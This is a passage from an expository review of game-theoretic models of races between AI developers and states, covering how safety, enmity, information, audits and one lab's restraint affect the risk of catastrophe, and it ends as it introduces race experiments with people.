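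All of this depends on the rival learning of the leader's restraint early enough to slow down. In the original game, both teams choose their safety levels at the same time, so the rival can't respond to the leader's choice. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the rival's choice as (1 − *e*) × *D* / *e*, or 0.2 here. If the rival can't revise that choice, a leader that raises its safety to 0.8 or 1 loses the race to the rival, and the risk is 80%.

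It also needs a rival that would like to be careful. Suppose that this one always takes 0.1, perhaps because its managers don't believe in the danger. The leader can now win with anything just under 0.4, for a risk of about 60%. If it insists on more, the careless team wins and the risk is 90%. No amount of extra care by the leader improves on that, because the rival doesn't use the room it is given. Against a rival like this the argument for going first is correct, at least on the model's assumption that only the first AI matters. (If the careless team finishes its own system afterwards, and the two failures are independent, going first leaves a risk of 96% and staying out leaves 90%.)

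Much therefore depends on whether a rival cuts corners because it has to or because it sees no need for precautions. Both kinds of rival will cut corners in a close race, so their conduct then can't distinguish them. A rival's conduct when it is comfortably ahead would be better evidence.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

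In one, nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. The authors thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route led to it. Suppose a team in this position shaves a small amount off its safety. Its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. The cost is extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when

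*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at total safety, if that comes to more than 1.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses a safety level of *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses *D* / *e*, as before.

The paper gives the resulting risks as formulas and graphs. Putting numbers into the formulas gives the table below, where each row after the first changes one thing.

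| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.6, *μ* = 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Five teams | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |

More enmity raises the risk under all three assumptions, and the risk falls when capability counts for more. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and only 1.3% with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to finish first when there are more teams.

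The paper reports, as a surprising result, that risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Its abstract also says that danger rises the more teams know, which is stronger than its formulas support. In the first row of the table, the risk is lower when teams know everything (48%) than when they know only about themselves (58%), but in the last row the order is reversed. When teams know everything, a single close rival is enough to make the leader reckless. When they know only about themselves, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, and as *μ* grows this becomes rare faster than having a close rival does.

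The paper's suggested remedies are merging teams, building trust, sharing technology, and steering research towards methods where cutting corners gains little. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add one such remedy to the model. Under a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Shrinking the winner's prize makes losing less painful, so the clause has the same effect as reducing enmity.

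In the earlier example, the lead was 0.3 and the enmity 0.6. If both teams pledge half the prize to causes they value nearly as much as winning (a "donation enmity" of 0.2 in the model), their effective enmity falls to about 0.33. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.9, which cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%. The leader's payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.81 and the rival's from 0.20 to 0.54, because a shared prize with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster is worth more to both teams than an undivided prize with a 50% chance.

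Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so the restraint is joint. The clause's weak point is enforcement. They acknowledge that a company that won such a race might be powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to hold it to the promise.

### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add it. Their players are two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety, and the chance that state 1 wins is

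exp(*m* × *k*₁) / (exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state that is ahead by 0.1 in performance wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10, and over 99% when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

Decisive races are generally more dangerous because sacrificing some safety does more to improve a developer's odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness when a technology is an improved version of something that already exists. If developers can count on more computing power to produce a better model, AI has moved towards the more decisive and dangerous kind of race.

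They apply this to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on several sides were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take, and their work became faster, more secret and less cautious. The order of events fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the work changed because the United States had entered the war.

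Luck also changes the result about information. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In the paper's main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, the two effects balance when *m* is about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Public capabilities make the race more dangerous when *m* is higher than that, and secret ones do when it is lower. As in Armstrong's model, states that don't know their own capability take the least risk.

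The paper's historical examples are only suggestive. One is the missile build-up of 1957–1962. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but by 1961 the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the build-up might not have happened if the Soviets had credibly revealed their real strength. Their example of the opposite effect is Sputnik, which everyone could see and which set off a close and hurried race.

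They chose these cases to illustrate the model, though, and the cases fit it only loosely. States in the model are uncertain about each other but know the correct odds, whereas the American estimate of Soviet missiles was wrong. The space race endangered few people other than those on board the spacecraft, so it is a weak example of a race that threatens everyone.

One extension of the model lets the loser's precautions count too, as they would if both sides ran risky tests along the way. Everyone then takes fewer precautions, because a state's own care slows it down as much as before but brings it only part of the benefit. If the two sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know their capabilities choose only 55% as much safety as they would if only the winner's counted (unless they would choose total safety anyway). The model averages the two sides' safety levels,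 so it still doesn't allow for a second developer adding a separate chance of disaster.

In the other extension, states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and autocracies are assumed to mind less than democracies. A democracy in this model takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than it would against another democracy, just as a careless rival lowered the leader's level of safety from 0.5 to 0.4. This narrows the gap in care between the two sides, and the case for going first depends on that gap.

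### Splitting an industry's resources among more firms

In the models above, a team's capability is fixed and precautions subtract from it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model each firm as dividing limited resources, such as computing power and researchers, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes the firm more likely to reach AGI first, while putting more into safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to lead to what the paper calls doom.

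The paper finds that when more firms share the same total resources, a larger share of those resources goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Armstrong's formula for teams with no information suggests why. A team benefits from its precautions only if it wins, and each of *n* equal teams has a one-in-*n* chance of winning.

In Armstrong's model, with every capability known, an enmity of 0.6 and *μ* at 1, going from three teams to two lowers the average risk from 59% to 48%. But those teams all have the same attitude to danger, so the result doesn't show whether the race becomes safer when the team that would have taken the most care leaves, which is the case people are arguing about. The result also assumes that the departing team's engineers don't join the remaining teams and make them faster.

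Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the risk is so large that reaching AGI goes from having a positive expected value for a firm to a negative one, yet the firms still race. In an account of the work from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

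A firm can rationally join a race that it wishes nobody would run. Suppose success is worth 100 to the firm that achieves it and nothing to the others, doom is worth −200 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 40% whether one firm races or several do. A firm that races alone expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, which is worse than the 0 it would get if nobody raced. But if its rival is going ahead, staying out is worth −80, while joining with an even chance of winning is worth 30 − 80 = −50, so it joins. Each firm would gladly stop if it were sure that the other would, which makes this a stag hunt. An executive in that position could sincerely call AI dangerous and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. Bueno de Mesquita makes a similar point about companies that call for rules on the whole industry. They may be sincere, even if their motive is the selfish one of wanting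 relief from the pressure to keep up.

The effect of extra resources also depends on the number of firms. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they also lower the chance that AGI ends in disaster, because firms spend enough of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources raise that chance. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few. The authors see some merit in mergers and in a cautious public project that competes with the private ones, but each helps only in some of the conditions they study.

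They find that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, contrary to the usual argument about unilateral restraint. The rival responded in roughly this way in the worked example, where its safety rose from 0.5 to 0.7 as the leader's rose from 0.8 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival kept racing even after a binding promise. When safety is set on a continuous scale, a rival that won't stop may still slow down a little.

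Both results depend on the rival seeing the restraint, believing it, and caring about the danger. Neither paper tests whether any company meets those conditions.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when competing firms deploy a risky AI system. They find that competition may lead firms to rush to be first or to wait and learn from a rival's mistakes. Rushing is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. On this account, a company that holds back a product might find its competitors waiting for someone else to go first.

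### What a single choice leaves out

The numbers in these models are not estimates of real quantities, because nobody has measured the enmity between two AI companies or worked out how many months a lead of 0.3 represents. The models can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, and sometimes that it could do either, but a 50% risk in a model does not mean that an actual race carries a 50% risk.

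These models also make large assumptions about precautions. In Armstrong's model, a developer can always make its system completely safe by giving up one unit of capability. If nobody knows how to make a very powerful system safe, even a long lead gives the winner only time to look for a way. When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in a journal in 2016, they added to the abstract that its lessons hold only if more realistic models confirm them.

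Developers in these models also cannot stay out of the race. In Armstrong's model, every team competes and one always finishes. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the same assumption among the limits of their own model and point out that most states have never started a nuclear weapons programme. Restraint in these models can only mean building more carefully. The models do not cover a developer that declines to build a capability, or one that builds it and keeps it in-house.

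The most serious omission in these models is time. A developer that chooses once can't start fast and slow down near the end, use its lead for testing after seeing how far behind the others are, or speed up again if a rival breaks its word. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about Armstrong's paper, objected that a lab might invest far more in safety once its managers came to believe their current work was dangerous. If so, learning more about one's own progress could reduce the risk, whereas in Armstrong's model it increases the risk.

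Repeated interaction also changes the effect of what developers know about each other. In a single round, knowing a rival's position can only change how hard each side competes. When developers meet repeatedly, it also lets them make their own restraint depend on what the others do, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Secrecy that looks safer in a one-shot race could therefore prevent an agreement in a repeated one. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can adjust their speed at every moment, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

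## Models in which developers respond to each other over time

Economists studying patent races first showed how competitors react to one another's progress. In a 1979 model by Glenn Loury, each firm decides once how much to spend on research. In models from the 1980s by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, competitors watch each other and adjust as they go. A competitor can then spend heavily early on to deter others, or catch up and overtake the leader, and one that falls too far back may give up.

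These patent-race models don't include a disaster that could harm both firms. The loser has wasted its research budget but has no reason to care how carefully the winner worked, and a firm that holds back only lowers its chance of winning. If a disaster could ruin both firms, holding back can protect a firm's own profits, and its rival may have something to lose by taking advantage of that restraint.

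### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, the firms face a hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

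Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns exp(*αA* − *βB*), where *α* is larger than *β*. A firm's own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but equal progress by both raises both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

The two most important strategies are racing, which means always moving at speed 1, and pacing, which means slowing down so that safety can keep up. Two firms that are level on the threshold pace by moving at speed *g*.

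Suppose that the hazard is the same at any height above the threshold, and call it *λ*. Let *r* be the rate at which the firms discount future profits. If both start level on the threshold and pace forever, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*), and each firm's future is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

times its current annual profit. If both race forever, profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but a disaster may end them at any time. Each firm's future is then worth

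1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

Comparing the two, joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.04, the right side is 0.02. Profits grow by 2% a year under pacing and 4% under racing, so a 2% yearly chance of disaster exactly cancels the benefit of racing. At a discount rate of 10%, pacing is worth 12.5 years of current profit. Racing is worth 14.3 years if the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, and 11.1 years if it is 3%.

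### Three regions of risk

That comparison shows what the two firms would choose if they could decide jointly. Each firm chooses for itself, so Fudenberg and Koh also work out which behaviour is an equilibrium. The answer depends on *α* and *β* separately, so let *α* be 0.10 and *β* be 0.06, which keeps the difference at 0.04.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
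| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), here 2% | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent joint pacing is not |
| Between 2% and 5% | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α*, here 5% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

The lower cutoff has the same value as in the joint comparison, but it follows from a different argument. A firm that races forever gets at least the joint-racing payoff, whatever its rival does. If that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing, nothing the rival does can make the firm keep to the slower pace.

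The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race regardless. If the firm slows down for a year, it ends up half a unit of capability below where racing would have taken it, which costs it about 5% of its profits from then on. If the rival slows down too, the firm recovers about 3 percentage points of that, leaving a loss of about 2%. When the hazard is between 2% and 5%, each firm wants to slow down if the other will, as in the stag hunt. Above 5%, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

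Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs in this example. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.8% and 2%. A hazard of 3% then moves from the middle region into the one where racing is no longer an equilibrium.

### Why a leader might let a rival catch up

In this model, danger depends only on the more capable firm's position, so a leader at the threshold can keep the world safe by pacing, even while its follower races to catch up. The leader gives up its advantage, but it benefits if the follower slows down after catching up.

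In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is on the threshold, the follower is slightly behind, and the hazard lies between the cutoffs. Racing on is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured against its current profit. Slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.340 if the follower then keeps racing, and the model's formulas give 0.370 if the follower slows down too. The leader therefore does better by slowing down only if the follower also slows down several moves later.

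A leader that starts above the threshold may race a little further before it pauses. If safety research is very far behind, the leader never pauses, because waiting for the research to catch up would take too long and the existing technology would stay dangerous throughout.

Each firm can also pace for as long as the other does and threaten to race forever after any breach. The threat is credible when the hazard is no higher than the upper cutoff, because racing is then a reasonable response to a rival that races. It supports permanent pacing exactly when both firms value pacing at least as much as racing.

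Both firms in this model face the same safety threshold. The follower is behind the leader but no less careful. The model therefore applies to rivals that catch up, but not to rivals that would be dangerous even while behind.

### When firms can't see each other's progress

AI companies often have internal models that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't observe the capability. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during this lag, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing once it finds out.

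In the middle region, permanent pacing then requires a short enough lag. With the earlier numbers, the model's formulas give a maximum lag of 4.8 years if the hazard is 3%, 2.2 years if it is 2.5%, and about five months if it is 2.1%. These times are as hypothetical as the rest of the example, but they show that the maximum lag shrinks as firms gain less from pacing. Above the upper cutoff, a secret sprint isn't worth the danger, so firms can keep pacing however long the lag is.

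Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator track a company's internal progress, which would shorten the lag. But they assume that a hidden model creates no danger until its owner deploys it. That assumption doesn't hold for an unreleased system that thieves could steal or that could escape control during testing.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can't restart after stopping. The danger comes from advancing the technology and ends once both firms have stopped. If one firm stops, the other becomes the only source of danger, and it continues only while each further step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of losing them all. Beyond a certain level of technology, the gain no longer exceeds that risk, so a firm that stops there can count on its rival to stop too. If each firm immediately sees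 when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race never goes past that level.

If firms learn late that a rival has stopped, each would prefer to stop second, once it has proof that the other has stopped. If the news is very slow, racing forever can be an equilibrium, in which case disaster is certain. If the news is quick and some further conditions hold, racing ends in finite time in every equilibrium, although the firms overshoot while they wait for each other.

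Doubt about the rival can do as much damage as slow detection. If each firm suspects strongly enough that the other is a type that never stops, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even when both firms are willing to stop. When there is doubt, faster detection lets a firm show sooner that it has stopped, but it also makes it more attractive to wait for the other to stop first.

### What one lab's restraint achieves among three

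In the two-firm models, restraint tends to succeed or fail completely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), quantifies a case in between. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research and keep to it throughout. Each lab's best share depends on what the others choose, so the model still shows how rivals react when one lab holds back.

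The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge grows over time, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. It also spends longer at each level, which is dangerous, but the extra knowledge outweighs this danger in most of the cases Gan studies. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three.

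Two forces make the labs go faster than they would jointly choose. One is competition for commercial leadership, in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality. When one lab slows down, all three are safer, but only that lab bears the losses from the delay.

Gan expresses both forces as a hurdle: how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. With *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a contest sensitivity *κ* (how much a month's head start improves the odds) and a prize that makes up a fraction *π* of everything at stake, a racing lab's hurdle is

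*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

For labs under a common rule, the hurdle is the discount rate *r*, which is 0.25% a month in Gan's scenario. The racing lab's hurdle is 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that, the hazard externality for 0.5, and the contest for the remaining 7.5.

| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
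|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule allowing at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and then chose a contest sensitivity that makes this rational, so the contest's large role partly reflects this assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. In that case, the hazard externality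 also explains more of the gap, on average, than the contest does. Gan also leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which helps explain why the best common rule is so close to a complete stop.

Gan then makes one lab hold back and lets the other two respond. All three start at a research share of 50%, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share in response | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, all three at the restrained share | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
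|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down only partly. By the model's formula, the drop from 50% to 35% delays their finish only from 18 months to about 20, because computing power keeps growing and research has diminishing returns.

Most of the benefit comes from the one lab's own restraint. Had the rivals stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to about 61%. Their response lowers it by only another four points, to 57%. This result depends on Gan's assumption that each lab adds a third of the danger. If a single racing lab were enough to create all the danger, as in RAND's game, one lab's restraint would achieve nothing unless the rivals also slowed down.

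A lab that cuts its share to 0.06% also finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Putting these figures into Gan's payoff formula shows that the lab's expected payoff drops by about a fifth, even though the world is safer, while each rival's roughly doubles.

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down too or speed up, depending on the ratio of the prize to what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With *N* labs, the others slow down if that ratio is above *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is below. The threshold is zero for two labs, so a rival always slows at least a little. It is 3 for three labs and 8 for four. Gan's baseline has a ratio of exactly 3, the threshold for three labs, so a slight slowdown has no effect on the rivals' pace and only a large one changes it.

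One lab's restraint affects the others in two ways. It improves their chances of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But it may also bring them closer to even odds, where an extra month's lead makes the most difference. The first effect is stronger when the prize is large, and the second is stronger when it is small.

### Publishing everything, and auditing everyone

Gan finds that open source can slow the labs to the same pace as a common rule would, although openness is usually expected to speed a technology up. If every lab immediately publishes every capability finding, no lab can get ahead, which removes the contest between them. Each lab's research also moves all three labs forward together, so no lab can gain time for itself alone, and this removes the hazard externality.

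In practice, labs publish late and omit details, and both the delay and the omissions restore a reason to race. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model excludes. A domestic industry that slowed down in this way might be giving its results to foreign competitors that had not slowed down. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why labs race than for justifying the publication of dangerous research.

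Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

The audits could still make the labs safer, but faster racing would offset part of the gain. If the audits raised every lab's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same amount of safety work and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. Making safety research more productive has a similar effect, and in most of the cases Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

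A voluntary pledge by all three labs to go slowly would do little better. Each would still gain by breaking it, because at that pace a month of delay reduces the hazard by much less than a racing lab would require to accept the delay.

### A rival that learns from the leader

When a leader halts, a rival that has been copying it may slow down too, even without choosing to. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower country that is six months behind the leader and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's findings. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader can therefore pause for longer than the size of its lead suggests before the follower catches up.

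This doesn't last, because the follower continues its own research and overtakes a leader that moves more slowly, unless the leader finishes first. In some of Gan's cases, rules that slow the leader late in the takeoff period lower its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. This happens because the follower catches up when both have very powerful systems, which this report defines as undercutting the restraint.

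Joint restraint also has a time limit. Computing power keeps growing while both sides pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. The other side needs 6.9 months' warning for the agreement to be worth the cost of monitoring, and after 18.9 months it no longer gets that much warning. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but whatever the payoffs, a pause on capabilities becomes easier to break if the supply of chips keeps growing.

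### Races in which waiting brings knowledge

A leader that slows down lets its rival get closer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller gap always makes the leader less careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies*, find that a smaller gap can also make the race safer. Theirs is the two-state model mentioned at the start for its trade-off between safety and speed.

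Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level each round. It can deploy the most capable version of the technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most capable version is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state at the third level can win without any risk. A state loses *e* in utility if its rival wins, where *e* is the enmity between the two, and both states lose 1 if there is a disaster.

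Waiting is attractive if a state expects to reach the safe level first, and much less so if it expects to lose. Stafford and colleagues find three patterns, at least for some ranges of the other numbers:

- With very low enmity, both states wait for the safe version, whether they are level or not.
- With moderate enmity, or a laggard whose technology is too weak to win, the laggard holds off. The danger grows if it catches up, because both then deploy.
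- With high enmity and a capable laggard, the laggard gambles on technology that it barely understands. The danger falls if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely.

A leader facing a desperate rival may also deploy early, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. So restraint that lets a rival catch up might make it less reckless or bring it into the race, depending on how desperate it was before.

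The model also shows how safety research can make disaster more likely. In the paper's example with an enmity of 0.3, one state is a step ahead. If deploying the most capable version carries a 21% chance of disaster, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and both deploy only the safer version if the laggard catches up. Under the model's rules, the overall chance of disaster then works out to about 4%. If better safety research cuts the 21% to 16%, both states deploy their most capable versions immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17%.

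The racing labs' response in Gan's model cancelled about a third of the benefit of better safety research, while the states' response in this model more than cancels it. Sharing safety research with a rival is therefore more reliably beneficial when the rival is already deploying its riskiest technology. A rival that is holding back a technology because it is too dangerous may deploy it after receiving the research.

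### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

In the models so far, a rival has at least some reason to respond to danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger may not affect the decision to race. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and is known for what it calls the "suicide region".

Two players could each deploy artificial general intelligence. Let *V* be its value, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the chance that it is safe, and *D* the cost of a disaster to each player. If the winner takes everything, the one that deploys first expects

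*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the one that comes second expects

−(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I* / *π*, however large *D* is.

Suppose that *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *D* is 500, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The first player expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and the second expects −100. Each would rather go first than second, but both would be better off if neither deployed. The values of *V* that create this situation make up the suicide region. In this example, it runs from 12.5, above which going first is better than going second, to 137.5, above which deploying is worth the risk. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 262.5 and does not change the lower one.

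A player that trusts itself more than its rival has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If it thinks the rival's system would have only a 70% chance of being safe, its loss from coming second rises from 100 to 150. It would then rush to deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. The larger the disaster it fears, the more it hurries. The premium expresses the argument for going first as a formula, and it can apply to both players, since each may believe that the other is less safe.

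Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. Tan prefers large deposits that a player forfeits for deploying an uncertified system, or a guaranteed share of the prize for whoever comes second. In the example, that share would have to be about 48% to bring the race into line with the players' joint interest.

But the cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan's second player always faces a rival that deploys, at the same moment and with the same safety, so the model has no option in which both wait. Tan acknowledges this and contrasts it with RAND's game, in which countries can still choose not to race. Because Tan's model assumes that rivals will build the technology anyway, its result can't show that they will.

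Tan's own formulas give a different result if one player has visibly dropped out. The remaining player then waits, because it gets −30 from deploying and 0 from waiting. On verification, Tan similarly concludes that a player has time to be careful if it is sure its rival can't deploy for a long time. This no longer holds when the rival gets close, and the player that is behind may then rush out an unsafe system.

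### Why the models disagree about rivals

Depending on the model, a rival may respond to restraint by stopping at once, slowing down a little, speeding up, or deploying. Much of the difference comes from what happens in each model if the rival holds back too. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger then ends, so the rival has a strong reason to stop. In Tan's model, somebody else deploys anyway, so the rival has no such reason. Gan's model, which has three labs, falls in between. When one lab holds back, each of the others still has a competitor and can remove only part of the danger by slowing down. This suggests that one developer's restraint is most likely to spread when only one serious rival is left.

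How developers respond to each other also depends on their expectations and on how much is left to win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same intermediate level of hazard can lead a follower that catches up either to slow down or to keep racing, and the technology does not determine which. In Gan's three-lab model, the size of the prize determines whether the other labs slow down or speed up.

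Except in Tan's saviour case, all these rivals agree with the restrained developer about how dangerous the technology is. The argument about careless rivals mostly concerns rivals that disagree with the restrained developer about the danger.

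## Race experiments with people and language models

In most of the models so far, developers work out their best move. Real people also copy each other, return favours and retaliate, and any of these habits could change how a rival responds to restraint. Two experiments from 2026 tested this by putting people, and then language models, into the same simple race. Both adapt the game in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The Anh Han is an author of that paper and of both experiments, so the experiments are not independent checks on each other.

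### How carelessness spreads by imitation

In the original game, developers from a large population meet in pairs and race to complete *W* rounds of work. In every round, each of them works safely or unsafely:

- Safe work moves at speed 1 and costs *c*.
- Unsafe work moves at a higher speed, *s*, and avoids the cost.
- The two developers split a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds.
- There is some chance that others find out about unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing from that round.

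Whoever finishes first wins a prize *B*, and developers that tie split it. A developer that always works unsafely has a chance *p* of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. If it works unsafely half the time, it runs half that risk.

Each developer follows one of three rules: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. Occasionally, a developer compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other has earned, the more likely the developer is to switch to the other's rule. Carelessness therefore spreads if careless developers earn more. This is similar to Alexander's multipolar trap, except that careful developers switch rules instead of disappearing.

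When the prize is far larger than anything earned along the way, the results reduce to two thresholds. Two safe developers tie, and each earns *B* / 2*W* per round on average. Two unsafe developers also tie, but they finish *s* times sooner and keep the prize only with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns (1 − *p*) × *sB* / 2*W*. Developers as a whole do better if everyone is safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

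But a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize. In a population split evenly between the two rules, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones, and so tend to be the ones that others copy, only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe work takes over and developers earn more that way. Between the two thresholds, unsafe work takes over even though it leaves every developer worse off. Above 78%, safe work takes over. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

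Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings. Their measure leaves out harm to everyone else, so unsafe work could be bad for society well below 33%.

The conditional rule doesn't help in a short race for a big prize. The unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round, and copying it from then on never closes the gap. The chance of being found out doesn't change these thresholds either, since a developer that is found out loses only a round's income.

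Both matter when the prize is far off and most of the money comes from the individual rounds. If *b* is 4, *c* is 1, and nobody ever finds out about unsafe work, conditionally safe developers, which are careful as long as their rivals are, can compete with unsafe ones once the risk of a setback passes 25%. Developers that are always safe need a risk of 64%. Conditionally safe developers are therefore much harder to displace, provided that the race is long enough for the ground lost in the first round not to matter.

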